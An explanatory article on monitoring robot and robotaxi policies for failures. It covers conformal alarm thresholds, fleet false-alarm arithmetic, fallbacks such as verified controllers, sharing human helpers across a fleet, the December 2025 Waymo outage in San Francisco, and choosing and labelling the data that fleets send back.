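The method uses peaks because a monitor checks the score many times in each rollout. With 50 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful rollouts would set off at least one alarm.

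Some scores naturally rise during a rollout, as SAFE's running total does, so Gu and colleagues use a version of the method with a threshold that changes over time. Seligmann and colleagues keep their threshold constant because some of their rollouts were much longer than others.

The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. It also applies only to successful rollouts. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, and a monitor with a useless score can meet the limit while catching almost none.

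### What the monitors caught

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six physical tasks with two policies, π0.5 (a successor to π0) and the smaller X-VLA, running each policy about 80 times on each task. Their baselines included STAC and ACE, which measures how widely 32 sampled chunks spread out. These are the results for π0.5 on five of the tasks, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms:

| Task | Failures caught, VLA-FAIL | False alarms, VLA-FAIL | Failures caught, ACE | False alarms, ACE |
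|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 14% | 29% | 12% |
| Drawer | 69% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| Kitchen | 89% | 12% | 82% | 12% |
| Stack T | 66% | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| Mixer | 33% | 0% | 77% | 1% |

For the sixth task, Cups, the paper prints identical figures for both policies, which looks like an error.

VLA-FAIL caught more failures than ACE on four of the five tasks, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% target on three. One reason is that it raises an alarm when either of its two signals crosses a threshold, so if each signal has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

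Seligmann and colleagues also calibrated on only 20 successful rollouts per task. With that few, the formula sets the threshold at the highest peak among them, so one odd rollout can push it high enough that the monitor misses most failures. The threshold can also end up too low. If 10% of successful rollouts peak above some level, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 does. But a threshold set too low by chance seems unlikely to account for the whole 33% on Drawer.

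Combining the two signals helped. On Blocks with π0.5, plan disagreement caught 82% of failures and feature distance only 3%, but on Drawer with X-VLA, feature distance caught 96% and plan disagreement 40%. Seligmann and colleagues found that plan disagreement works well when the robot moves jerkily, while feature distance is better at catching endless retries. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

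The full VLA-FAIL monitor increased π0.5's computing time from 77 to 78 milliseconds per chunk, whereas the baselines were too slow to run live, so the team had to test them on recordings. Feature distance usually raised its alarm earlier than plan disagreement because it needs no smoothing. On a measure that combines precision with delay, where lower is better, VLA-FAIL scored 0.10 on Stack T with π0.5, and the best baseline scored 0.13.

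Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on a Franka robot arm running π0-FAST, with 13 tasks and 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each. They trained the probe on 10 tasks and kept the other three for testing. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. SAFE reached 87% on the training tasks and 64% on the new ones. The best baseline, which measured the distance from stored successes and failures, reached 80% and 60%. The probe is therefore much less useful on new tasks, where operators are likely to need it most.

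Warning time is hard to measure fairly when failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. LIBERO, the simulated household test, ends a rollout when the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds would appear to detect failures perfectly. To prevent this in their ROC-AUC results, Gu and colleagues cut off every rollout of a task at the length of the shortest one.

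People also marked the moment in each failed rollout when they would have taken over. SAFE could raise its alarm before this moment, and with π0-FAST on LIBERO it predicted 40% of the failures after just the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the probe was probably recognising difficult tasks or starting positions. Such an early warning is still useful, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect a grasp going wrong.

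Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with SAFE and other baselines on ten long LIBERO tasks, averaging results over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, and how far into a failed rollout the first alarm came on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. With OpenVLA, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 77%, against 69% for the simpler version of SAFE, and its first alarm came 33% of the way through on average, against 64%. With π0, the two monitors were about equal, with a balanced accuracy of 87% and a first alarm roughly 40% of the way through.

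Prediction seems to have contributed to the OpenVLA result. ReAP's detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 74% and raised its alarm 45% of the way through. An extra alarm can't delay the first warning, but it can add false alarms, so the rise in balanced accuracy is better evidence than the earlier warning. Warning time means little by itself. With π0, another baseline, Diff-DAgger, raised its alarm 16% of the way through, earlier than any other monitor, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

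Park and colleagues report that their more precise training raised balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the strongest earlier probe. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks and a physical arm. Their monitor was 13.1% more accurate than one based on a vision-language model and ran more than 2,000 times as fast.

### When deployment differs from calibration

The conformal guarantee requires the new rollout to be interchangeable with the calibration rollouts. Suppose a warehouse installs new lamps, and the scores of successful rollouts rise slightly, so that 15 in every 100 now peak above the old threshold. The false-alarm rate has tripled, although the monitor is unchanged. A change in conditions can also lower the scores of failed rollouts, and the monitor then misses more failures without any sign that it is doing so.

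So the guarantee is weakest at the edge of the training distribution, where the policy also needs the most monitoring. The engineer can restore the guarantee by collecting new successful rollouts under the new lamps, but only after someone notices that the lamps matter.

Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. On three of their five benchmarks, SAFE raised false alarms on more successful rollouts than the guarantee allowed at the chosen level. None of the baselines met the guarantee consistently either.

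Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to fix this by deliberately changing the conditions before deployment. They added irrelevant objects to the scene, reworded instructions, or did both, then reran the policy and recorded whether it succeeded. They used these altered rollouts along with the ordinary ones to train a SAFE-style probe and set its threshold. They then tested the probe under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

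Their main measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On a physical arm, the altered rollouts raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81 with the π0-FAST policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0. The scores also separated failures from successes significantly better for both policies.

On π0, both monitors scored well below what an alarm on every rollout would have achieved, an F1 of 0.73, because more than half of the test rollouts failed. On π0-FAST, the same rule would have reached 0.77, above SAFE and slightly below SAFECAST. The monitors' F1 scores are averages over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, and few operators would accept even 10%. The averages don't show whether a 5% target would hold.

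Altering both the scene and the wording worked better than altering only one. In simulation with OpenVLA, F1 was 0.96 with both and 0.92 with visual changes alone. The team also trained a probe entirely in simulation, using altered rollouts from the physical robot only to set its threshold. It beat a probe trained and calibrated on the small set of physical recordings, which is encouraging for operators who have few recorded failures of their own.

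SAFECAST helps only to the extent that its altered rollouts resemble the changes that actually occur. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

### False alarms across a fleet

Most alarms can be false when failures are rare, even if the guarantee holds. Suppose a fleet of parcel arms runs 50,000 rollouts a day, 1% of them fail, and the monitor catches 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate.

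- Failures: 50,000 × 1% = 500
- True alarms: 500 × 80% = 400
- Successful rollouts: 50,000 − 500 = 49,500
- False alarms: 49,500 × 5% = 2,475

Only 400 of the 2,875 alarms are real, or about 14%. The monitor also misses 100 failures.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because failures are so common in them. In the SAFE trials on the Franka arm, half of the rollouts were failures by design. With the same 80% detection and 5% false alarms, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

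| Rollouts that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The balanced accuracy is 87.5% in every row, so an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms will be false. Improving the policy also makes each alarm less likely to be correct unless the monitor improves too.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and detection to 60%, the fleet would have 300 true alarms and about 248 false ones a day. More than half of the alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss 200 failures a day instead of 100. A fleet of this size could collect the 199 successful rollouts needed for the 0.5% guarantee in a few minutes, but those rollouts would represent only the conditions during that time.

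The right threshold depends on how much time and effort each alarm takes. If a person spent one minute on each of the 2,875 alarms, the work would take 48 hours a day, or six people on eight-hour shifts. If an alarm only makes the arm pause and take another picture, or marks a recording to send back for later study, 2,475 false alarms may be acceptable for catching 400 failures.

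## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot's response, which engineers call a fallback, is safer than carrying on. The robot can slow down, retry, stop, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person for help, but each option is safe only under certain conditions.

### Slowing, retrying and stopping

Slowing down gives the robot more time and shortens its braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. A gripper that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s but 2.5 cm from 0.5 m/s. The extra time helps only if the robot or a person uses it to correct the motion. The Waymo car in San Antonio, for example, slowed down for the flooded road but kept going.

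A retry is safe if the first attempt did no damage, and worthwhile if it has a fresh chance of working. If each grasp has an independent 70% chance of success, allowing three attempts raises the overall chance to 97%. But a glossy bag that slipped out of the gripper once will probably slip out of an identical grasp again. The robot should therefore change the angle or grip point each time and make only a limited number of attempts.

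To stop safely, a robot needs a position it can hold indefinitely without endangering anyone or blocking the way. A parcel-handling arm can usually lock its joints where it is, and the main consequence is that the belt stops. A car in a live lane has to pull over first, because other drivers may hit it or get stuck behind it, so its steering and perception must keep working for some time after the alarm. A two-legged robot in mid-step would topple if it froze, so it has to put its foot down and regain its balance before it stops.

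A stop that is safe at first can also become unsafe. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

### Switching to a verified controller

A verified controller is a program simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do under stated assumptions. It might only know how to brake along the current path. The learned policy does the useful work, and the verified controller takes over when the policy is about to put the robot beyond rescue. The switch works as follows:

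1. Before deployment, engineers calculate the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the verified controller can bring the robot to safety. They allow for delays and the largest expected sensor error.
2. While the robot runs, the policy proposes a command.
3. A switching program predicts the robot's state at the next check if it carries out that command.
4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over at once.
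5. The policy regains control only after the robot has stayed well inside the set for a while, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

Suppose a gripper is moving towards a shelf at 1 m/s, and the switching program checks it every 0.1 seconds. The verified controller takes 0.05 seconds to respond, during which the gripper travels 5 cm, and then needs another 10 cm to brake. Allowing 2 cm for sensor error, the gripper must be at least 17 cm from the shelf when the verified controller takes over.

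| Distance now | Distance at next check if the policy continues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | 22 cm | The policy can continue |
| 22 cm | 12 cm | Switch now, and the gripper stops about 7 cm from the shelf |
| 12 cm | 2 cm | Too late, because stopping takes 15 cm |

The switch has to happen at 22 cm, before anything has gone wrong. A monitor that correctly predicts a collision at 12 cm warns too late for this fallback to work.

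If the robot starts inside the recoverable set and every approved command keeps it there, the verified controller can always keep it safe. This guarantee depends on the engineers' assumptions. If a heavy parcel halves the braking force, the gripper needs 25 cm to stop and hits the shelf even if the verified controller takes over at 22 cm. The guarantee also fails if the distance reading comes from a camera model and is wrong, so the verified controller is safer with a separate distance sensor.

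### Fallback planning and learned safety filters

Braking in a straight line is often a poor fallback for a car or a legged robot. A planner can instead prepare an escape before each part of a motion. Before a car enters a junction, for example, the planner looks for an escape route to a safe stopping place on the far side. If it finds one, the car goes ahead, and the planner looks for a new route from the car's next position. If the planner can't find one, the car follows the last route the planner found. That route is still usable as long as other traffic has stayed within the limits the planner assumed.

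For soft parcels and camera images, engineers may not be able to calculate the recoverable set by hand. A learned safety filter estimates it with a network:

V(s) = min( m(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Here, m(s) is the safety margin in state s, with negative values meaning failure, and s′ is the state after command a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it takes the safest commands from s onward. The filter passes the policy's command if V(s′) is above zero. Otherwise, it substitutes a safer command, ideally one close to the policy's.

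The same formula can steer a robot away from unfamiliar states. The engineer defines m(s) as the smaller of two margins, one for known failures and one for familiarity, both scaled so that zero is the limit. If the policy's command would leave a failure margin of 0.4 but lead to a view with a familiarity margin of −0.1, the filter rejects it. Another command with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 would pass, even though it brings the robot closer to a known failure.

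A strict familiarity limit also blocks actions that would have worked, as most of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts against new backgrounds did.

The network behind the filter also needs examples of failure. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network to estimate the risk of a failure that only a person could fix, such as a fall. For a simulated humanoid, they trained it on 19,625 recorded steps, including 376 failures, and used its estimates to call for help before a fall, without changing the robot's commands directly. They found it harder to train an accurate network for physical arms with camera images.

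### Sharing helpers across a fleet

Asking a person is safe if the robot can wait without causing harm, the person can see enough to judge the situation, and the answer arrives in time. In a fleet, the answer may be late because every helper is busy.

Fleet-DAgger is a set of rules for deciding which robots get help. It gives each robot a priority score at every time step and assigns each free helper to the highest-scoring robot without one. The helper must stay for a minimum time, since a very short intervention may leave the robot in the same trouble. The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend puts robots that have failed and need a reset first, then robots with uncertain policies, then robots at high risk of failing.

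They judged each rule by its return on human effort:

(M ÷ N) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + helper time)

M is the number of helpers, N is the number of robots, and helper time is measured in hundreds of time steps. If 10 helpers spend 199 units of time on 100 robots that complete 600 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ 200 = 0.3. If the robots complete the same 600 tasks with 99 units of their time, the return doubles to 0.6.

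In simulations with 100 robots and 10 helpers, the recommended rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the helpers were trained programs, and the team assumed they could switch between robots instantly and always understood the situation. With one helper for all 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the helper could reset them.

Choosing at random which robots to help sometimes worked nearly as well as the recommended rule, or better. After training, the team ran the policies with no help except resets. The humanoids completed 771 tasks when their training had used the recommended rule and 746 when it had used random help. On a task where a robotic hand turned a cube, random help did better, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. In a physical trial with four arms and two people, the recommended rule did only slightly better. Hoque and colleagues suggest that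 the rule's uncertainty score works less well with people, who may choose arbitrarily between two equally good actions. A robot can then be uncertain about which action to take without needing help.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that focuses on when to ask a person for help. Its world model uses recent camera images to predict 20 possible futures. One predictor estimates whether these futures lead to a failure similar to ones people have corrected before, and another measures how far they are from familiar states. If either detects a problem, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over.

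The threshold for unfamiliar states adapts to how often people intervene in each task:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2u)

The share of operation without human intervention is u, and θ is the percentage of recorded states that count as familiar. When u is 0.2, θ is about 86%, so the most unusual 14% of states would trigger an alert. When u is 0.9, only about 6% would. The paper's printed formula uses the share with intervention, which would make the system stricter as the robot improved, but its plot uses the share without intervention. With either definition, the system responds the same way whether people intervene less because the robot has improved or because they are tired.

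A physical arm doing ten tasks succeeded without human help 25% of the time in the first round, 52.5% in the second and 71.5% in the third, with retraining between rounds. With help, it succeeded 92.5% of the time in the second round and 96.3% in the third. By the third round, simulated robots succeeded 96% of the time with help but only 40% without it, so much of their success still depended on people.

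Agreement between the alerts and human interventions ranged from 99% for positioning a coffee mug to 45% for turning off a tap. The trials involved five operators and slow tasks in which mistakes were easy to correct. The team expects faster tasks to be harder.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each request takes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need 30 seconds of help every five hours, or 18,000 seconds:

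1,000 × 30 ÷ 18,000 = 1.7 busy helpers

Two helpers would still be too few, because requests sometimes arrive together. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) implies that about 76% would wait with two helpers and about 3% with five.

Now suppose a storm or power cut makes every vehicle ask for help every ten minutes:

1,000 × 30 ÷ 600 = 50 busy helpers

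If the operator has only ten helpers, they can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer about once every 50 minutes. It drives for about ten of those minutes and waits for about 40. Stopping to wait is safe for one vehicle, but here roughly 800 are stopped at any moment, and they block the streets.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left Waymo cars stationary at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting, which added to the congestion.

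The problem built up gradually. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars handled the early stages without much trouble, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, they had met many more dark signals and sent more requests. Waymo told reporters at 4 p.m. that it was still operating (Mass Transit, 2026). At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

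In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to retrieve it. The figure is for stops, although some accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars. Many cars probably stopped more than once, since Waymo had just over 800 in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

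Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

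The backlog may have had causes besides the number of staff. By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If 800 cars each needed 30 seconds of help every ten minutes, they would occupy 40 assistants. If staffing was similar in December, requests must have come more often or taken longer than that, or many assistants must have been unavailable. More frequent requests are plausible, because a car in a blacked-out district can reach another dark traffic light within a minute.

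Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". But the fallback was also poorly suited to the event, because a car that pulled over before asking for confirmation could have waited much longer without blocking anyone.

The order in which staff respond also matters. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Fleet-DAgger would not necessarily find those cars, because it assumes that the robots are independent.

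Remote assistants give the cars advice but can't drive them away. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Driverless-car companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

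Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer confirmation requests should reduce the backlog, but the cars now have to be right more often without a person checking. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described better staffing for major incidents, more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. Its representatives could not say how many staff it had added.

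Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Flooding can also stop several cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

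## Choosing and labelling the data that fleets send back

Stopping a robot or sending it help deals with one incident. To prevent the next one, engineers need a recording that lets them work out what went wrong, and they have to find it among the thousands of uneventful recordings a fleet makes every day.

### What a recording has to contain

Suppose the parcel arm drops an envelope beside the belt. The video shows the drop, but not whether the policy opened the gripper too early or the envelope slid out while the gripper was closed. To tell which happened, an engineer has to compare the command with what the gripper did. New demonstrations may fix the first fault, but the second may need a new gripper pad.

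| Recorded item | Why an engineer needs it |
|---|---|
| Camera images, joint readings, forces | They show what information the policy had |
| Intended actions | The full chunk shows where the policy was heading, even if the robot dropped part of it |
| Executed actions | A gap between command and movement suggests a worn joint, a heavy load or a safety filter that stepped in |
| Software version and calibration | The fault may belong to a release that the fleet no longer runs |
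| Interventions | Without them, a rollout that a person rescued looks like a success |
| Outcome | Smooth motion doesn't prove that the parcel arrived |

Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, describe a similar record for research robots that adds measurements from external tracking equipment. They also synchronise every device to a common clock. If a camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the joint sensors, a gripper moving at 1 m/s appears 10 cm from its true position.

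The system keeps recordings of failed tasks as useful data, labelled with the outcome, but handles incomplete or corrupted recordings separately. Otherwise an engineer might blame the policy for a failure caused by a loose camera cable.

### Why operators can't keep everything

Haddadin and colleagues estimate, for planning purposes, that one richly equipped robot recording around the clock would produce 38.41 MB of data a second after compression, or 3.32 TB a day. Video makes up only half of this, because the robot also logs joint and force readings up to 1,000 times a second. Uploading one day's data over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about three days. A parcel arm with two cameras would produce much less data.

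People also have limited time to review the data. If each of a fleet's 50,000 daily rollouts lasts 30 seconds, watching them all takes 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of the footage would be repetitive. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) note that common situations heavily outnumber rare ones in driving data, and they argue that the vehicle itself should choose what to record as the data arrive.

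A robot can hold the last few minutes of data in memory and save them when a trigger fires. A trigger is a rule for choosing which moments to save and send back. If the trigger misses a moment, engineers can't recover it once the robot has overwritten it.

### Triggers and what they miss

| Trigger | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Moments when a person took over | Failures that nobody was watching |
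| Monitor alarm | Moments when a failure score was high | Failures that look normal to the monitor |
| Near miss | Hard braking, small clearances, high forces | Mistakes made gently |
| Silent second model | Moments when two models chose differently | Mistakes that both models make |
| Outside complaint | Harm that other people noticed | Harm that nobody reported, or reported too late |
| Difference from stored data | Unfamiliar situations | Failures in familiar situations |
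| Random sample | An unbiased selection of ordinary operation | Most rare failures |

Interventions are especially useful because the person taking over also shows what the robot should have done. But people often take over after the mistake has happened, so the recording has to include the seconds before the takeover. People also take over for convenience, and a reviewer may then mistake a good rollout for a bad one.

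A near-miss trigger is usually a threshold on a raw signal, such as braking harder than 4 m/s², so it could easily have missed the Waymo car that slowed gently for the flood in San Antonio. Reis and colleagues also describe triggers that search for concepts. An engineer could use one to collect images of standing water from the fleet, but these triggers work only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

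In what the car industry calls shadow mode, a second model receives the same sensor data as the active policy and computes its own commands, but they never reach the motors. If the active policy moves the gripper 3 cm left while the second model would move it 1 cm right, the 4 cm difference can trigger a recording. On a car with a human driver, the system can compare the model's commands with the driver's actions.

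In shadow mode, a company runs a new model alongside the active policy without letting it control the robot. If both were trained on the same recordings, they probably share many mistakes, which comparing their outputs won't reveal. They may also disagree harmlessly, such as about which side of a bottle to pass. Shadow mode can't show how the new model's errors would compound, because every new image comes from the active policy's motion.

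Complaints can reveal harm that no sensor detects. For example, a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, which would not have appeared in any car's recording.

### Finding failures and counting them

The fleet in the earlier example runs 50,000 rollouts a day, of which 500 fail, and its monitor flags 2,875 rollouts, including 400 of the failures. The failure rate among flagged rollouts is 14%, while the rate across the whole fleet is 1%. Dividing the 400 detected failures by all 50,000 rollouts gives 0.8%, which is closer only because this monitor detects 80% of failures. If new lamps cut detection to 40% and the robots still failed as often, the count would fall to 200 and the fleet would seem twice as reliable.

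A random sample of 1,000 rollouts avoids this problem. If reviewers find 10 failures in it, they can estimate the failure rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. But engineers then have only 10 failures to study, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

An operator can combine the monitor's flags with random sampling by having reviewers check all 2,875 flagged rollouts and a random 1,000 of the 47,125 others. Each rollout in the sample represents about 47 unflagged ones, so if reviewers find 2 failures there, the monitor probably missed about 94. Adding the 400 failures found among the flagged rollouts gives a total of about 494. Because the estimate of missed failures rests on only 2 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 340. A random sample of 3,875 rollouts, the same number in total,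 would measure the failure rate about as precisely, but it would contain only about 39 failures for engineers to study instead of 402.

Some outcomes take so little data to record that the operator can count every one. The scanner can log whether it read the label on each parcel, which takes a few bytes and no video. The operator then knows exactly how many labels went unread, but not how many parcels the gripper crushed.

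### Labels from people and from models

A label can give the outcome of a rollout, the cause of a failure or the action the robot should have taken. A reviewer may judge the outcome in seconds, but finding the cause can require going through the whole record, and supplying the correct action may require an expert to demonstrate it. Companies would therefore like a model to label at least the outcomes.

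*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Each model judged from the instruction and a recording whether the robot had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. The models did well when they could judge success from which object had moved. On an assembly dataset where success depended on fine contact between parts, none exceeded 60%.

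The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and worse than the models they were built from. Navasardyan and colleagues examined one general-purpose model's reasoning and found that it tended to call ambiguous attempts successes. More reasoning didn't help, but cropping the image to the part that showed whether the attempt had succeeded raised Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points. Cropping corrected 223 judgments and made 160 correct ones wrong. None of the models used force or sound, although four of the sources had recorded one or the other. Success might be easier to judge on an arm with a pressure sensor in its gripper.

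Developers' own tests can give much stronger results. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings from a robot model that was in the training data. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the judge's ROC-AUC was 89%, slightly below the 90% of the model Chen started from. *TOPReward* (2026) reports 96.5% for a method that needs no training on success labels, but on only 279 attempts from one benchmark. Operators should test a judge on their own robots before relying on it.

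A robot's own report of success is not a reliable label. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated episodes in which the robot had reported success, 500 from a transfer task and 500 from an insertion task. The robot had failed in 238 of the transfer episodes and 159 of the insertion episodes. The simulator varied the objects' positions and friction, so these figures don't predict failure rates in a working fleet.

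The damage from wrong labels depends on how the operator uses the labels. Suppose a judge correctly labels 60% of failures and 94% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 77%. In the parcel fleet, it would label 300 real failures and 2,970 successes as failures, so the operator would measure a failure rate of 6.5% instead of 1%. But among the 46,730 rollouts it labelled as successes, only 200, or 0.4%, would be failures. Those rollouts may be clean enough to use as examples for a policy to copy, unless the 200 failures are all the same kind of near-success, such as a parcel resting just short of the scanner.

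### Tracing a failure to its training examples

Engineers can see from a label that a rollout failed, but they may also want to know which demonstrations led the policy to act that way. They could delete one demonstration, retrain, and see what changes, but the Siemens packing team would have needed 2,535 training runs to do this for every episode.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. *TUCO* (2026) gives the standard formula:

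influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ℓ for the training penalty on demonstration z, and f for a measure of performance on the case that went wrong. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to θ, and H is the curvature of the average training penalty.

For example, a policy might have one parameter, the distance it moves the gripper. If three demonstrators moved it 3, 3 and 6 cm, the policy learns to move it 4 cm under the squared penalty. The right distance was 3 cm, so the squared error f is 1, ∇f is 2 and H is 2. For the 6 cm demonstration ∇ℓ is −4, so its influence is −2 × ½ × (−4) = 4. Each 3 cm demonstration has an influence of −2. A positive influence means that giving the demonstration more weight would increase the error, so the formula correctly attributes the error to the 6 cm demonstration.

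Deleting one demonstration out of three reduces its weight by a third, so the formula predicts that the error will fall by 4/3. If the engineer retrains without it, the policy moves 3 cm and the error falls by 1. The estimate is a local approximation, so it is good for ranking demonstrations but less reliable for predicting the exact change in error.

Real policies have so many parameters that engineers must approximate H as well. A robot's success also depends on a whole sequence of actions, and a small error on one image may not matter. *CUPID* (2025), which Agia includes in his dissertation, uses completed rollouts to estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's expected return, or total reward. Engineers can then remove harmful demonstrations or pick the most useful new recordings.

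*Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that applying influence functions directly to robot demonstrations gave noisy scores and tended to select near-duplicates. As part of its remedy, it scores each training example by its largest influence on any one test example instead of its average influence. An average would give a low score to a recovery that matters in only one of 100 test examples.

These methods can rank only existing demonstrations. If no demonstration includes a torn envelope, the methods will still rank one first, but deleting it won't teach the robot to handle torn envelopes.

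### Two weeks in a library

In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues tested the whole loop from deployment to improved model. Their robot, Scanford, had an arm on a wheeled base and spent two weeks photographing shelves in the East Asia Library, where most books are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, read the titles and call numbers, although many labels were faded, damaged or partly hidden.

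The team avoided hand-labelling the training images by using the library's catalogue:

1. The robot's location narrowed the possible books to one section of the catalogue.
2. The model received this list with each photograph and wrote down the books it saw, from left to right.
3. A program compared the model's answers with the catalogue entries and checked that neighbouring books were in a plausible order.
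4. Photographs that scored above a threshold went into the training set with the model's labels.

The catalogue alone couldn't label the photographs, because some books were on loan or stored elsewhere. The check kept 5,019 of 8,232 photographs. It probably discarded many of the hardest ones, since it removed those the model had misread. This bias could build up over several rounds of retraining.

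The team tested the retrained model on 71 hand-labelled photographs of 10 shelves. Its accuracy at identifying books rose from about 32% to 71.8%. Google's Gemini, without retraining, scored 43.7%. The retrained model also improved at reading difficult text from outside the library, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,352 photographs, about a quarter of the total, and the rest added little.

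Scanford scanned 2,103 shelves in ten four-hour days. Librarians estimated that the same work would have taken a person 18.7 hours, less than half the robot's time. People had to intervene 26 times, for under five minutes each. Twelve of the interventions came on one day, when the shelves were unusually low and the robot may have had more trouble sensing its position.

The study shows that a working robot can collect data that improve the model it uses. But the retrained model was used only to read books, and the arm moved through preset heights, so the study doesn't show that the same process would improve a policy that controls motion.

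### How much is deployment data worth?

Many people in robotics believe that deploying more robots is the way to improve them, because real data are scarce and rare events turn up only in large amounts of data. The library results support this view, as do the results from Sirius-Fleet's physical arm, which succeeded without help more often after each round of retraining.

The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most deployments teach a robot little. Customers need success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the task to the same objects in the same places. The robot then rarely encounters anything new, and as it improves it produces fewer failures to learn from.

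A robot that makes 1,000 attempts a day fails 20 times at a 98% success rate but only once at 99.9%. A hundred robots at 99.9% would still produce 100 failures a day, which is the best argument for collecting data from many robots. But if they all handle the same bags at identical stations, those failures may be repeats of the same few faults.

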